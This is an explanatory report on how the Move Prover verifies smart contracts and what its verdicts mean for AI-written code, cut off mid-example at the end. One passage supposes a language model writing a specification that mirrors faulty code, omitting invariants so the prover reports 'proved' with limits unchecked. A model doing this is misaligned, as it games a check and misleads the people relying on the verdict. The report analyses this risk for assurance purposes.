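# What the Move Prover's "proved" and "not proved" can guarantee about AI-written smart contracts

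## What is a verified smart contract, and what would a verification gate do?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. People run the program by sending it transactions, and it can hold and pay out currency or other assets under its own rules, without a bank or anyone else approving each payment. A smart contract is verified when a tool has checked that its code meets a specification, a formal statement of what the code must do, for every possible input.

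The Move Prover checks contracts written in the programming language Move against their specifications. Its verdict is "proved" when its solver shows that every condition generated from the code and the specification holds. This report counts any other outcome as "not proved", whether it is a counterexample (concrete values for which the code breaks the specification), a timeout, or an "unknown" from the solver.

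Language models now write contract code, and a verification gate would be a simple way to decide which of it to trust. The gate is a rule that a contract may be deployed only if the Move Prover returns "proved". How much protection this gives depends on what the prover checks the code against, and understanding that requires some knowledge of Move and its specifications.

### Why faults are costly

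On 22 May 2025, attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, whose contracts are written in a dialect of Move. SecurityWeek reported that they exploited a fault in an open-source library that the exchange's contract relied on. According to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, the fault was in an overflow check, which should stop a number from getting too large for the space set aside for it. Because the check was wrong, an attacker could deposit a tiny number of tokens, get credit for an enormous deposit and withdraw real assets against it.

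About $61 million from the Cetus hack had moved to Ethereum, another blockchain, before Sui's validators (the operators who confirm transactions) froze the remaining $162 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. Recovering the frozen money took a public vote, which validators with 90.9% of the stake approved, according to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). It also took a change to the blockchain itself, which The Defiant's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* describes as a hard fork, and few victims of a faulty contract can count on such measures.

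On Aptos, another blockchain that uses Move, developers can upgrade published code unless they have declared it immutable, as Aptos Labs' *The Move on Aptos Book* explains. Many introductions are therefore wrong about Aptos when they say that nobody can change a contract after deployment. An upgrade can fix the code for later transactions, but it doesn't bring back assets that were already lost. Aptos checks that an upgrade keeps the existing data layouts and the signatures of public functions, but the upgrade can still change what those functions do, so a verification gate would need to check upgrades as well as the first deployment.

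Model-written code has already played a part in one loss. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reported that the lending service Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million of bad debt in February 2026, after a code change co-authored by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The code ran without crashing, but it priced a token worth around $2,200 at little more than a dollar. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* adds that the auditor who first blamed the model later softened the criticism, because senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell's code was not in Move and the reports mention no formal proof, so the case is not evidence for or against provers.

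### The parts of Move that matter here

Move began as the language of Diem, a blockchain project led by Facebook. Move's designers had formal verification in mind from the start, according to *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2022).

Move code is organized into modules, which are named bundles of data types and functions published at an address on the blockchain. Data that persists between transactions is stored as resources, each located by its type and an address. An account balance, for example, can be a resource of type `Account` stored at its owner's address. Only the module that declares a type can change data of that type, so outside code has to call the module's public functions to change it.

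An address is a number that any program can write down. Authority comes from a separate type, the signer, which represents a user the blockchain has authenticated, for instance by a cryptographic signature. Only the Move virtual machine, which runs the programs, can create a signer, as Aptos' *Signer* notes.

Finally, a transaction can abort, which stops execution and cancels every change the transaction has made to storage. Move has no way to catch an abort and continue, as Aptos Labs' *Abort and Assert* explains. The sender still pays the processing fee. Programmers mostly trigger aborts through `assert`, which tests a condition and aborts if it is false. Contracts normally refuse requests by aborting, so a large part of any Move specification lists the conditions under which the contract aborts.

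### A transfer and its specification

Dill and colleagues illustrate the prover with a function that moves an amount from one balance to another. Here is the code, with some names changed and the error codes left out. The lines marked "added" are corrections from the paper's appendix.

```
module Account {
  struct Account has key { balance: u64 }

  fun withdraw(owner: address, coins: u64) acquires Account {
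    assert(coins <= AccountLimits::max_decrease());             // added
    let balance = &mut borrow_global_mut<Account>(owner).balance;
    assert(*balance >= coins);
    assert(*balance - coins >= AccountLimits::min_balance());   // added
    *balance = *balance - coins;
  }

  fun deposit(owner: address, coins: u64) acquires Account {
    let balance = &mut borrow_global_mut<Account>(owner).balance;
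    assert(*balance <= Limits::max_u64() - coins);
    *balance = *balance + coins;
  }

  public(script) fun transfer(
    from: &signer,  // who pays
    to: address,    // who receives
    amount: u64
  ) acquires Account {
    let sender = Signer::address_of(from);
    assert(sender != to);
    withdraw(sender, amount);
    deposit(to, amount);
  }
}
```

Users call `transfer`. The sender, `from`, must be a signer, so nobody can send from an account they do not control. The recipient, `to`, can be any address. The function rejects a transfer from an account to itself, then calls `withdraw` and `deposit`. Those two accept a bare address, which is safe only because they are private, so no code outside the module can call them. Each fetches a balance from storage (`borrow_global_mut`), makes its checks and writes the new value.

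The specification is a separate text that never runs on the blockchain:

```
spec transfer {
  let sender = Signer::address_of(from);
  aborts_if sender == to;
  aborts_if !exists<Account>(sender);                                // added
  aborts_if !exists<Account>(to);                                    // added
  aborts_if bal(sender) < amount;
  aborts_if amount > AccountLimits::max_decrease();                  // added
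  aborts_if bal(sender) - amount < AccountLimits::min_balance();     // added
  aborts_if bal(to) + amount > Limits::max_u64();
  ensures bal(sender) == old(bal(sender)) - amount;
  ensures bal(to) == old(bal(to)) + amount;
}

// helper
spec fun bal(owner: address): u64 { global<Account>(owner).balance }

// rules for every account
invariant forall owner: address where exists<Account>(owner):
  bal(owner) >= AccountLimits::min_balance();

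invariant update forall owner: address where exists<Account>(owner):
  old(bal(owner)) - bal(owner) <= AccountLimits::max_decrease();
```

The `let` line gives the sender's address a short name, and `bal` is a helper that looks up the balance at an address.

Each `aborts_if` line gives a condition under which `transfer` must abort. By default, the prover also requires that `transfer` not abort if none of these conditions holds. The seven lines are therefore a complete list of reasons to refuse a transfer: the sender and recipient are the same, one of the two accounts does not exist, the sender has too little money, the amount is above the permitted decrease, the sender would drop below the minimum balance, or the recipient's balance would exceed the largest number that 64 bits can hold. (The last line can add the amount to the recipient's balance without overflow because integers in specifications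 have no upper limit.) Aptos' *Move Specification Language* documents two exceptions. The `aborts_if_is_partial` setting allows a function to abort under conditions that are not listed. And if a function has no `aborts_if` line, the prover by default accepts any abort behaviour.

The condition in an `ensures` line must hold whenever the function finishes without aborting. `old(...)` gives an expression's value at the start of the call. Together, the two lines require the sender's balance to fall by exactly `amount` and the recipient's to rise by exactly `amount`.

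The invariants apply to the stored state at every address that has an `Account`, not to a single function. Unless a developer suspends them, the prover checks them after any instruction that could break them. The plain `invariant` requires every balance to stay at or above a minimum. The `invariant update` compares storage before and after a change and requires that no balance fall by more than `max_decrease` in one step. Developers can also attach an invariant to a data type. Chen's *The Move Prover* gives the example of a field `index` that must always stay below 4.

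The example doesn't use two other kinds of clause. One is `requires`, which states a precondition. If `transfer` had the clause `requires amount > 0`, the prover would assume a positive amount when checking `transfer`, and it would report an error wherever verified code might call the function with zero. But the clause has no effect when the contract runs, so an outside caller could still send zero. Aptos therefore advises developers to avoid `requires` on public functions.

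A `modifies` clause lists the storage a function may change. `transfer` would have two, `modifies global<Account>(sender)` and `modifies global<Account>(to)`. Without them, it may change any `Account`, and the specification above restricts a third person's balance only through the two invariants. The clause matters most for functions that a developer has marked as opaque. When the prover checks code that calls an opaque function, it uses the function's specification and ignores its body. According to Aptos Labs' *Compositional Specifications*, the prover checks that an opaque function's `modifies` clauses cover everything it changes.

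Without the added lines, the prover rejects the example for two unrelated reasons. First, the specification doesn't list the abort that correctly occurs when the code looks up the balance of a missing account. Second, the code never checks the limits, so a transfer could break either invariant. The fix adds two checks to the code and four conditions to the specification.

### What the gate would decide

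A verification gate admits a contract, or an upgrade to one, only if the verdict is "proved". Diem had a similar rule for merging code. Dill and colleagues report that every change to its framework, the Move code that ran the blockchain's accounts and currencies, had to pass the prover before entering the public repository. The framework was about 8,800 lines long, with 6,500 lines of specification (both counts include comments), and the team that wrote the code also wrote and maintained the specifications. A gate for AI-written contracts would rely more heavily on the verdict, which might replace a careful human reading of the code. The risks include theft as well as accidents. Aptos' *Overview* of the prover lists well-resourced adversaries among the threats it should protect against.

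Such a gate conflates two questions, whether the code meets its specification and whether it meets the intention. The intention is what the people relying on the code want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The prover works only on the first question, because it receives only the code and the specification. The answers can combine in four ways, shown here for a gate whose verdict always matches the answer to the first question.

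| Meets the specification? | Meets the intention? | Example | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The corrected `transfer`, for users who want exactly the listed behaviour | Correct acceptance |
| Yes | No | The corrected `transfer`, for an issuer who also wants to stop frozen accounts from sending | False acceptance |
| No | Yes | The corrected `transfer` plus a check for frozen accounts, with the specification unchanged | False rejection |
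| No | No | The original `transfer`, which ignores the limits | Correct rejection |

Both errors in the table occur because the specification leaves out frozen accounts. The `aborts_if` lines form a complete list of abort conditions, so this omission lets the careless code through and also blocks the careful code, which aborts in a case that isn't listed. Real verdicts add other errors, such as when a timeout gives "not proved" for code that may well meet its specification.

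### Where a language model comes in

Chen calls the specification the hard part of formal verification, and Dill and colleagues concede that good specifications are too hard to write. It is natural to have a model write the specification as well as the code, but how much assurance "proved" gives then depends on who wrote each one.

When a person writes the specification and a model writes the code, a proof is informative because the model did not set the standard its code has to meet. The person may still have left something out, but that risk is the same when a human programmer writes the code.

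A model can instead write a specification for code that already exists. A specification that describes the code faithfully also describes its faults. Given the original `transfer`, the model could list the aborts that the code performs, omit the two invariants and obtain "proved" with the limits still unchecked. Such a specification is almost useless for testing whether the original code was right, but a person can read it, and the prover will flag later changes that depart from it.

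A model can also write both the code and the specification from a description in English. Suppose the request is that no account may lose more than 1,000 coins a day, and the model misreads this as a limit on each transfer. It sets `max_decrease` to 1,000, adds the check to the code and writes the update invariant in the specification. The code satisfies the specification, so the prover returns "proved", but an account can still lose 1,000 coins ten times in one day. The prover can't detect the mistake because its input doesn't include the English request.

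## How does the Move Prover reach a verdict?

The Move Prover translates each function and its specification into a logical formula, without running the contract. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The corrected `withdraw` function from the account module is small enough to follow from source code to verdict.

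### Simplifying the code

The Move compiler turns source code into bytecode, the lower-level instructions that the blockchain's virtual machine executes. The prover works on the bytecode and merges it with the specification from the source. *Towards Practical Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) calls the bytecode the "source of truth" because it is what runs. A proof about the source text would miss any mistake that the compiler introduced.

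The prover then removes references. `withdraw` changes a balance through a mutable reference, which gives direct access to the stored number. In many languages, two references can point to the same data, so a verifier has to work out whether a write through one changes what the other reads, and the possibilities multiply quickly. Move avoids this problem because its borrow checker allows a piece of data to have either one mutable reference or any number of read-only references at a time. No other code can read the balance while `withdraw` holds its reference, so the prover can safely use a copy. It reads the balance, does the arithmetic on the copy and writes the result back at the end.

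Sometimes code chooses between two references while it runs, for example to charge one of two accounts. The prover then records where the copy came from so that it can write the result back to the right place. Dill and colleagues note that such cases are rare in real Move programs.

Next, the prover turns the specification into `assume` and `assert` statements and inserts them into the code. An `assume` is a fact the solver may use, and an `assert` is a claim it has to prove. Each `requires` clause becomes an assumption at the start of the function, and each `ensures` clause becomes an assertion at the return. The `aborts_if` lines become two assertions, that none of the listed conditions holds where the function returns and that at least one holds where it aborts.

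The prover also assumes the invariants at the start of a function and asserts them after every write that could break them. For an `invariant update`, it saves a snapshot of storage before the write, so that it can compare the two states. After these steps, `withdraw` looks roughly like this:

```
withdraw(owner, coins):
  assume every account holds at least min_balance
  if coins > max_decrease: abort
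  if owner has no Account: abort
  b = Account[owner].balance              // copy
  if b < coins: abort
  if b - coins < min_balance: abort
  b = b - coins
  save a snapshot of storage
  Account[owner].balance = b              // write back
  assert every account holds at least min_balance
  assert no balance fell by more than max_decrease
         since the snapshot
```

The function has no `ensures` or `aborts_if` lines of its own, so the two invariants supply its only assertions.

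Generic code, which works for many types, needs one more step. `Account` holds a single currency, but a developer could write an `Account<Currency>` that holds any currency. The prover replaces generic functions with specialised copies, which is called monomorphization. To cover every currency at once, it checks a copy for an invented type with no special properties, and whatever it proves about that type is true of every currency.

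Move uses types to locate data in storage, which complicates the checking of generic functions. Suppose a function creates an `Account<Currency>` and then an `Account<USD>` at the same address. It can succeed when `Currency` is euros, but when `Currency` is dollars, the second step always aborts because the address already holds an `Account<USD>`. The prover looks for overlaps like this and checks an extra copy of the function for dollars. In 2022, Dill and colleagues had an informal argument, but not yet a full proof, that the extra copies cover every case.

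### A verification condition, written out

The simplified program goes to Boogie, a verification tool with its own small programming language. Boogie produces a verification condition, which is the formula for the solver. *Securing Aptos Framework with Formal Verification* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prover generates one condition covering all the assertions in each function, or in each specialised copy of a generic function.

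In the part of the `withdraw` condition that concerns the minimum balance, B(x) is the balance at address x before the write and B′(x) is the balance after it. The owner's address is o, the number of coins is c, the minimum balance is m, and the largest permitted decrease is d. "Every x" means every address that has an account.

```
Assumptions
  (1)  B(x) ≥ m for every x           the invariant held at the start
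  (2)  o has an account               the lookup did not abort
  (3)  c ≤ d                          the decrease is within the limit
  (4)  c ≤ B(o)                       the owner has enough coins
  (5)  B(o) − c ≥ m                   enough remains afterwards
  (6)  B′(o) = B(o) − c               the write changes this balance
  (7)  B′(x) = B(x) for every x ≠ o   and no other

Claim
       B′(x) ≥ m for every x
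```

The verification condition is that the assumptions imply the claim. No program could test this by trying every combination of balances, so the solver instead looks for values that satisfy all seven assumptions but violate the claim, meaning that B′(x) < m for some address x.

Suppose there were such an address x. If x is the owner's address, (6) gives B′(x) = B(o) − c, which is at least m by (5). If x is any other address, (7) gives B′(x) = B(x), which is at least m by (1). In both cases the new balance is at least m, so no such values exist. This proves the claim for every amount, every set of balances and any number of accounts.

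The assertion about the largest decrease is easier. The owner's balance falls by c, which is at most d by (3), and nobody else's balance changes.

The original `withdraw` lacked the checks behind (3) and (5). The solver could then choose a minimum of 10, a balance of 12 and a withdrawal of 5. These numbers are a counterexample because they satisfy the remaining assumptions but leave the owner with 7 coins.

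### The solver's answers

If no values satisfy both the assumptions and the negated claim, the solver answers "unsatisfiable" and the prover reports success. If the solver finds values that do, it answers "satisfiable" and the prover reports an error with those values. The solver can also answer "unknown" or run out of time. Phrases such as "for every x" make the general problem undecidable, so no solver can settle every formula of this kind. Aptos Labs' *Move Prover User Guide* gives a default limit of 40 seconds, though the solver may not always stop by then.

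The solver gives a counterexample as values for Boogie's variables, and the prover translates it back into Move terms. It prints the line where the error occurred, the steps that led there and some of the values. In an example much like the transfer one, Dill and colleagues show a call to `withdraw` with account `0x19` and amount 15,724. The call aborts because the account is missing, a case that the uncorrected specification leaves out. A counterexample shows that the code and the specification don't match, and a person has to decide which to change.

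The printed values do not always make the cause obvious. In an example from the Aptos Labs guide, a function adds 1 to a counter that can hold at most 255. The prover finds the overflow, but its message gives only the counter's address and the line that aborted. Developers can print more values with the `--trace` option, though this makes the problem slightly harder for the solver.

The solver can also return values with an "unknown" result. Dill and colleagues explain that the prover tries to turn these values into an error message too, so a message with concrete values does not always show that the solver confirmed a violation.

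### Checking one function at a time

`transfer` calls `withdraw` and `deposit`. By default, the prover inlines each called function, inserting its body at the place of the call. It assumes that the assertions in that body hold, because it checks them separately when it verifies the called function itself. Inlining lets the prover compare the `aborts_if` lines of `transfer` with aborts inside `withdraw` and `deposit`.

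If a developer has marked `withdraw` as opaque, the prover uses its specification in place of its body:

1. It asserts the `requires` clauses of `withdraw`.
2. It aborts if one of the `aborts_if` conditions holds.
3. It gives arbitrary new values to all storage that the `modifies` clauses list.
4. It assumes the `ensures` clauses, which limit what those new values can be.

The result for `transfer` then depends on how precise this specification is. Suppose the only `ensures` clause of `withdraw` were `bal(owner) <= old(bal(owner))`. The clause is true, but it allows the balance to fall by any amount. The solver could pick a fall of 3 coins for a transfer of 5. The prover would then reject `transfer` for failing to take exactly `amount` from the sender, even though the code is correct and hasn't changed.

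Inlining avoids this problem because the body contains every detail. But each body the prover inserts makes the formula larger, so Dill and colleagues recommend inlining only for small groups of functions. For larger programs, someone has to write precise specifications for the functions in between, even if users of the contract never call those functions directly.

Whichever method the prover uses, the result for `transfer` assumes that `withdraw` and `deposit` pass their own checks and that someone has already verified the imported modules. If `withdraw` fails, the prover reports the error in `withdraw`, and Dill and colleagues note that developers can ignore the result for the caller. A gate would therefore need "proved" for every function in a package and for everything the package imports. By default, `aptos move prove` checks all of a package's source files, but its `--filter` option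 limits the check to some of them. A gate that used this option could admit a package with failing functions in the other files.

### Why invariants hold against new code

The invariants of the account module should hold after every transaction, including transactions that use modules nobody has written yet. The proof is by induction over the blockchain's history. Before the first transaction, there are no accounts in storage, so none can be below the minimum. For every later step, the prover assumes that the invariant holds at the start of each function and proves that it still holds after each relevant write. If no step can break the invariant, it holds for as long as the blockchain runs.

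Most verifiers check invariants only at the end of public functions, and an early version of the Move Prover did the same. Dill and colleagues switched to checking after each write. This makes the formulas simpler, because a single write usually changes little, and it lets the prover use the invariants in the middle of a function. For instance, if an invariant guarantees that every account has a currency record at the same address, the prover can conclude that looking up an existing account's record will not abort.

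Some invariants have to be false briefly while the code runs. For example, an invariant that requires two stored numbers to match is false after the code updates the first number and before it updates the second. A developer can suspend the invariant for the function that makes the first update. The prover then checks the invariant in the code that calls this function, immediately after the call. Developers can't suspend invariants for public functions, because code that isn't available to the prover may call them.

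Once proved, an invariant also holds regardless of the code in modules that other people, including attackers, publish later. For each invariant, the prover determines a cluster, a set of modules that contains every function able to break the invariant. If such a function suspends the invariant, the cluster also includes its callers. A module outside the cluster can't write to an `Account` directly. It can only call the public functions, which the prover has already shown to preserve the invariant.

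Dill and colleagues describe a design that gives outsiders too much access. A module called `Store` holds a number and has a public function, `write`, that sets it to any value. A second module, `Actor`, declares the invariant that the number must be greater than zero. When the prover verifies `Actor`, it also has to check `write`, and it reports an error because any caller could write a zero. The fix is to let only `Actor` call `write` and to suspend the invariant inside `write`. The prover then checks the invariant in `Actor`, whose own function rejects zeros.

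The guarantee does not extend to an upgrade of a module inside the cluster, because the upgraded code may contain new writes.

### Calls to unknown functions

Inlining requires the body of the called function, and the opaque method requires its specification. Since late 2025, Move on Aptos has allowed calls for which the prover may have neither. A contract can store a function like any other value and call it later, so the code that runs depends on what someone has stored. This is called dynamic dispatch. Grieskamp, Zhang and colleagues extended the prover to handle it in *Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move* (2026).

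Their main example is an automated market maker, a contract that holds reserves of two assets and lets people exchange one for the other. The creator of a pool supplies the pricing function. If the reserves are x and y and a trader pays in an amount a of the first asset, the function p(x, y, a) determines how much of the second asset the trader receives. The specification doesn't fix a formula for p. It has four invariants that any pricing function must satisfy:

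```
p(x, y, a) never aborts
p(x, y, a) ≤ y
if a₁ ≤ a₂, then p(x, y, a₁) ≤ p(x, y, a₂)
(x + a) · (y − p(x, y, a)) ≥ x · y
```

The second invariant prevents a payout larger than the reserve. The third ensures that a trader who pays in more never receives less, and the last prevents a trade from reducing the product of the two reserves.

In Move, developers write such conditions with behavioral predicates, which refer to a function's specification without naming a particular function. `aborts_of<f>(x)` is true if `f` aborts on input `x`, and `result_of<f>(x)` is the value `f` returns. `requires_of` and `ensures_of` stand for its preconditions and postconditions.

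If the prover can identify the function behind a function value `f`, it treats a call to `f` like any other. Otherwise, it follows the same four steps as for an opaque function, with behavioral predicates in place of the missing specification. It asserts `requires_of`, treats the call as aborting if `aborts_of` holds, gives arbitrary values to whatever `f` may modify, and assumes `ensures_of`.

This is enough to verify the pool's `swap` function, which adds a to the first reserve and takes p(x, y, a) from the second. The pricing function can't abort, and the subtraction can't go below zero because the payout is at most y. `swap` can therefore abort only if x + a is too large for 64 bits. The last invariant is that the product of the reserves doesn't fall. None of these steps depends on how p calculates its result.

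The harder work falls on whoever creates a pool, because the prover then has to show that a specific function meets all four conditions. One candidate, which charges no fee, is y · a / (x + a), rounded down. Rounding down can only reduce the payout, so

```
(x + a) · (y − p)  ≥  (x + a) · y − y · a  =  x · y
```

and the last condition holds. The prover verifies this function without help. A second candidate looks up a fee in storage, and the prover rejects it because it aborts if the fee record is missing. Once the developer adds checks and a default fee, the proof succeeds with a hint of one or two lines.

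For harder properties, Grieskamp and colleagues expect developers to need longer hints or assumptions that the prover accepts without proof. A specification must also name every type of stored data that an unknown function may change, so developers can't yet describe a function that may change anything. The paper leaves programs with a large or open set of possible functions, such as those that load modules dynamically, to future work.

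The evidence so far comes from the prover's own tests. They include 19 modules about function values, with roughly 240 functions that verify and 66 errors the prover is supposed to detect. No benchmark on a larger collection of contracts existed at the time of the paper, because function values were such a new language feature.

### Speed and scale

The prover's first large test was Diem's framework, and it verified all of it in a few minutes. Dill and colleagues write that the tool had frustrating and sometimes random timeouts before their changes, and that afterward it almost always finished in under 30 seconds.

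The prover took 7.3 seconds on the largest module, `DiemAccount`, which had 2,554 lines, 64 functions and 32 invariants. An earlier prover had taken 9.9 seconds on an older, smaller version, even though the team had excluded some of its most complex functions because they timed out. The team credits monomorphization with much of the improvement in reliability, but could not measure the effect of each change separately because the framework, specifications and language were also changing.

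Park and colleagues later verified the Aptos Framework, the contracts that define coins, staking and other basic operations on Aptos. They got these results on an Apple M1 Max computer:

| Package | Verification conditions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Move standard library | 138 | 2.1 seconds |
| Aptos standard library | 338 | 18.7 seconds |
| Aptos framework modules | 525 | 85.6 seconds |

The function `block_prologue` runs at the start of every block, and if it aborted, the network could not produce new blocks. The team proved that it never aborts as long as its preconditions hold, although its execution involves 96 functions in 22 modules. While working on the proof, they found and fixed several possible overflows, including one in the calculation of staking rewards.

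These figures show that a gate could check a large codebase within minutes, provided people have already written specifications that the prover can handle. The timed runs all succeeded, so they don't measure how long the prover takes on faulty code. Some of the proofs also needed special preparation. For example, Park and colleagues avoided timeouts on 128-bit arithmetic functions by verifying them on 8-bit numbers instead.

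### What Aptos and Sui use now

Aptos still uses the Move Prover and distributes it with its command-line tools. The prover relies on Boogie and, by default, the solver Z3, but developers can use the solver cvc5 instead. According to Grieskamp and colleagues, Aptos uses the prover to verify its core code for staking, metering and code deployment, and runs it as part of automated testing. The Aptos Labs guide explains how to use the prover as Diem did, as a submit blocker, which is a test that code must pass before it can enter a repository.

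Recent versions give developers more ways to help the solver. Aptos Labs' *Proofs and Inference* describes proof blocks, where a developer can supply intermediate steps or split a problem into cases, and lemmas, general facts that several proofs can share. It also describes an inference engine that derives specifications from existing code. A person or a language model has to supply a loop invariant for every loop, meaning a statement that is true before and after each pass.

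Sui has a separate tool, the Sui Prover. According to Sui, the company Asymptotic built it for its own audits and then released it as open source. The tool also uses Boogie and Z3, but Asymptotic's *Sui Prover* shows that its specifications are themselves Move functions. Each is marked `#[spec(prove)]`, states the preconditions, calls the original function and then states what must be true of the result. Kuna Labs used this format for a vault that issues shares, with one condition to rule out an overflow and another on how the share price may change.

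The security company Certora offers a second prover for Sui. Its rules are also written in Move, using Certora's own library, according to the *Sui Prover Setup and Specification Guide*. Developers who move a contract from Aptos to Sui would have to rewrite its specification for either Sui prover, and a gate on Sui would depend on a different translation from code to formula than one on Aptos.

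## What does "not proved" tell us about the code?

The Move Prover can return "not proved" because the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, the solver needs more help, or the prover can't handle the input. Only the first of these is a reason to distrust the code.

### A fault in the code

Park and colleagues found a real fault in the Aptos function `store_signer_cap`. It saves a capability, a stored permission to act as a certain address, for the blockchain's governance system. In outline, the faulty version worked like this:

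```
store_signer_cap(caller, address, capability):
  abort unless caller is one of 0x1, 0x2, ..., 0xa
  if 0x1 has no governance record:
    create a record at the caller's address
  add (address, capability) to the record at 0x1
```

In the source code, `aptos_framework` is the caller and `@aptos_framework` is the fixed address 0x1. The code treats the two as the same, but the caller can be any of ten reserved addresses. If 0x2 calls the function before a record exists, the function creates the record at 0x2, looks for it at 0x1 and aborts.

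The specification requires an abort for every caller except 0x1, so that call satisfies it by accident. A call from 0x2 breaks the specification when 0x1 already has a record, because the function adds the capability and returns normally. The specification also requires the stored address to be a reserved one, which the code did not check. The team fixed the function by adding both checks.

The team blamed the code rather than the specification because they knew who was supposed to call the function. They also found rounding errors and a possible division by zero while specifying how staking rewards are calculated. They credit both the counterexamples and the close reading that a specification requires, so they may have found some of these faults before the prover returned any result.

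### A fault in the specification

The uncorrected account module has a fault in its specification, which leaves out the abort for a missing account, and another in its code, which ignores the balance limits. A gate that recorded only "not proved" would record the same result for both.

Abort conditions are easy to leave out of a larger program's specification. According to Dill and colleagues, a transaction in Diem's framework typically had dozens of abort conditions, many of them from functions that the transaction called.

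The same counterexample can point to a fault in the code or in the specification. In the Aptos Labs guide, the counter that overflows at 255 passes once its specification lists the overflow as a reason to abort. That is the right repair if the counter should stop at 255. If it counts votes in a large election, changing the specification would only hide the problem, and the developer should use a bigger number type instead.

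### A missing loop invariant

Correct code with a correct specification can also fail because the prover doesn't know enough about a loop. This function, adapted from Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap (2026), in *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference*, raises `b` to the power `n`:

```
fun pow(b: u64, n: u64): u64 {
  let r = 1;
  let i = 0;
  while (i < n) {
    r = r * b;     // aborts if the product exceeds 64 bits
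    i = i + 1;
  };
  r
}
```

The prover can't follow the loop for every possible `n`, so it uses induction. It first checks that the loop invariant holds before the first pass. It then gives `r` and `i` arbitrary values, assumes the invariant, runs the body once and checks that the invariant still holds. After the loop, it can use only the invariant and the fact that `i` is at least `n`.

Without an invariant, the solver has no constraints on `r`. When checking that `pow(3, 2)` returns 9, it could set `r = 7` and report an error, although no run of the code gives that result. The security company OtterSec (2022) traced a puzzling message about a "havocked" variable (one given an arbitrary value) to this step.

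Two invariants are enough here, `i <= n` and `r = b^i`. When the loop ends, `i` is both at most `n` and at least `n`, so it equals `n` and `r` is `b^n`.

An opaque function with a weak specification causes the same trouble, as in the earlier example of `withdraw` and `transfer`.

### Counterexamples that can't happen

The value `r = 7` is a spurious counterexample, one that no real execution can produce. Spurious counterexamples can also come from storage, because the prover checks each function starting from every stored state the declared invariants allow, including states the contract can never reach.

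The Aptos function `update_stake_pool` shows how this happens. It uses a stored index to find a validator's entry in a list of performance records, and it aborts if the index is too large for the list. Unless an invariant rules this out, the solver can start with an index of 5 and a list of three records. Park and colleagues therefore added an invariant that every active validator's index must fall within the list. The prover checks this invariant against the rest of the code rather than assuming it. If that check had failed, the code might have been able to produce an out-of-range index.

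Certora's prover for Solidity, the main language of Ethereum contracts, has a similar problem because it doesn't check whether a counterexample's starting state is reachable. Bartoletti and Lipparini (2026) note in *Neuroforger* that sorting real violations from spurious ones often takes slow manual analysis. Their tool avoids that analysis by running the counterexample. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes contracts and transactions that would violate a property, and a test environment executes them. If the violation doesn't occur, the tool sends the model an explanation and asks it to try again. A similar replay could confirm many of the Move Prover's counterexamples, provided it built the starting state from real transactions.

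### A timeout on correct code

With its two invariants in place, `pow` still has to get past the solver. Grieskamp and colleagues describe a session in which a language model worked on the function together with an automatic analysis tool. The tool derived a correct condition for when `pow` aborts. If M is the largest 64-bit number, the condition is:

```
there is a y with 0 ≤ y < n such that b^y · b > M
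```

In words, the multiplication overflows on at least one pass. For example, `pow(10, 19)` succeeds because 10^19 fits in 64 bits, but `pow(10, 20)` aborts on its last pass.

The prover timed out on this condition. The specification defines `b^k` recursively as `b^(k-1) · b`, so each time the solver applies the definition, it gets a smaller power that it can expand again. According to the prover's diagnosis, the solver applied the definition at least 55,793 times within the 5-second time limit.

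The model then added lemmas showing that the products never decrease. If `b` is 0, every product is 0. If `b` is at least 1, each product is at least as large as the one before. An overflow on any pass therefore means that the last product is also too large, so the model could replace the search for `y` with a single test:

```
n > 0  and  b^(n-1) · b > M
```

This version passed. The executable code had not changed, and both abort conditions describe the same behaviour, so the earlier timeout was not evidence of a fault in `pow`. The session used a shorter time limit than the default 40 seconds, and the paper doesn't report whether the first version would have passed with more time.

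### Unsupported features and tool errors

Some rejections happen before the solver receives a formula. Fu, Xu and Kim (2025), in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs*, had a language model write specifications and gave it the prover's error messages. Calling ordinary Move functions that the prover couldn't translate into Boogie, for instance because they returned early, was among the most common errors. A specification also can't call functions that change storage. Sometimes the model called functions that didn't exist. Errors like these mean the specification needs rewriting, but they aren't evidence of how the contract behaves.

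In other cases, the contract uses something the prover doesn't support. Grieskamp and colleagues note that the prover can't yet handle references that pass through function values. Fu and colleagues left Sui contracts out of their tests because the Move Prover isn't compatible with how Sui stores data. The prover can also be wrong, and the Aptos Labs guide calls it "an evolving tool with bugs and deficiencies".

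### Why some correct code will always fail

Better engineering can remove many of these failures, but not all of them. A sound verifier never returns "proved" for code that breaks its specification. For a language as expressive as Move, no sound automatic verifier can both stop with an answer on every program and prove every program that meets its specification.

The usual argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If the ideal verifier existed, it could make that decision. For any program P, we could write a function that runs P and then aborts, and specify that the function never aborts. The function meets this specification exactly when P runs forever, so the verifier would return "proved" if P never stops and "not proved" if it does.

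One objection is that blockchain transactions always stop, because the sender pays for each step and the money runs out. But Move's specifications can cause the same problem without any loop in the code. They allow statements about all integers, with no upper limit. Take a function that does nothing and give it this specification, where p is some polynomial with integer coefficients:

```
ensures forall x: num, y: num, z: num: p(x, y, z) != 0
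```

The function is correct exactly when the equation p = 0 has no integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial with any number of variables, whether such a solution exists. An ideal verifier could decide this by checking functions that do nothing.

A sound gate, one that never admits code that breaks its specification, has to reject some correct code if it must always answer in finite time. The theorem doesn't establish how much correct code is rejected, or whether any useful contract is affected. A person or a model may still be able to complete a particular proof by adding a lemma, as happened with `pow`.

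### Small edits that change the verdict

A solver's answer can also depend on details that have no logical meaning, such as the names of variables or the order of the assumptions. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, explain one cause with a short example:

```
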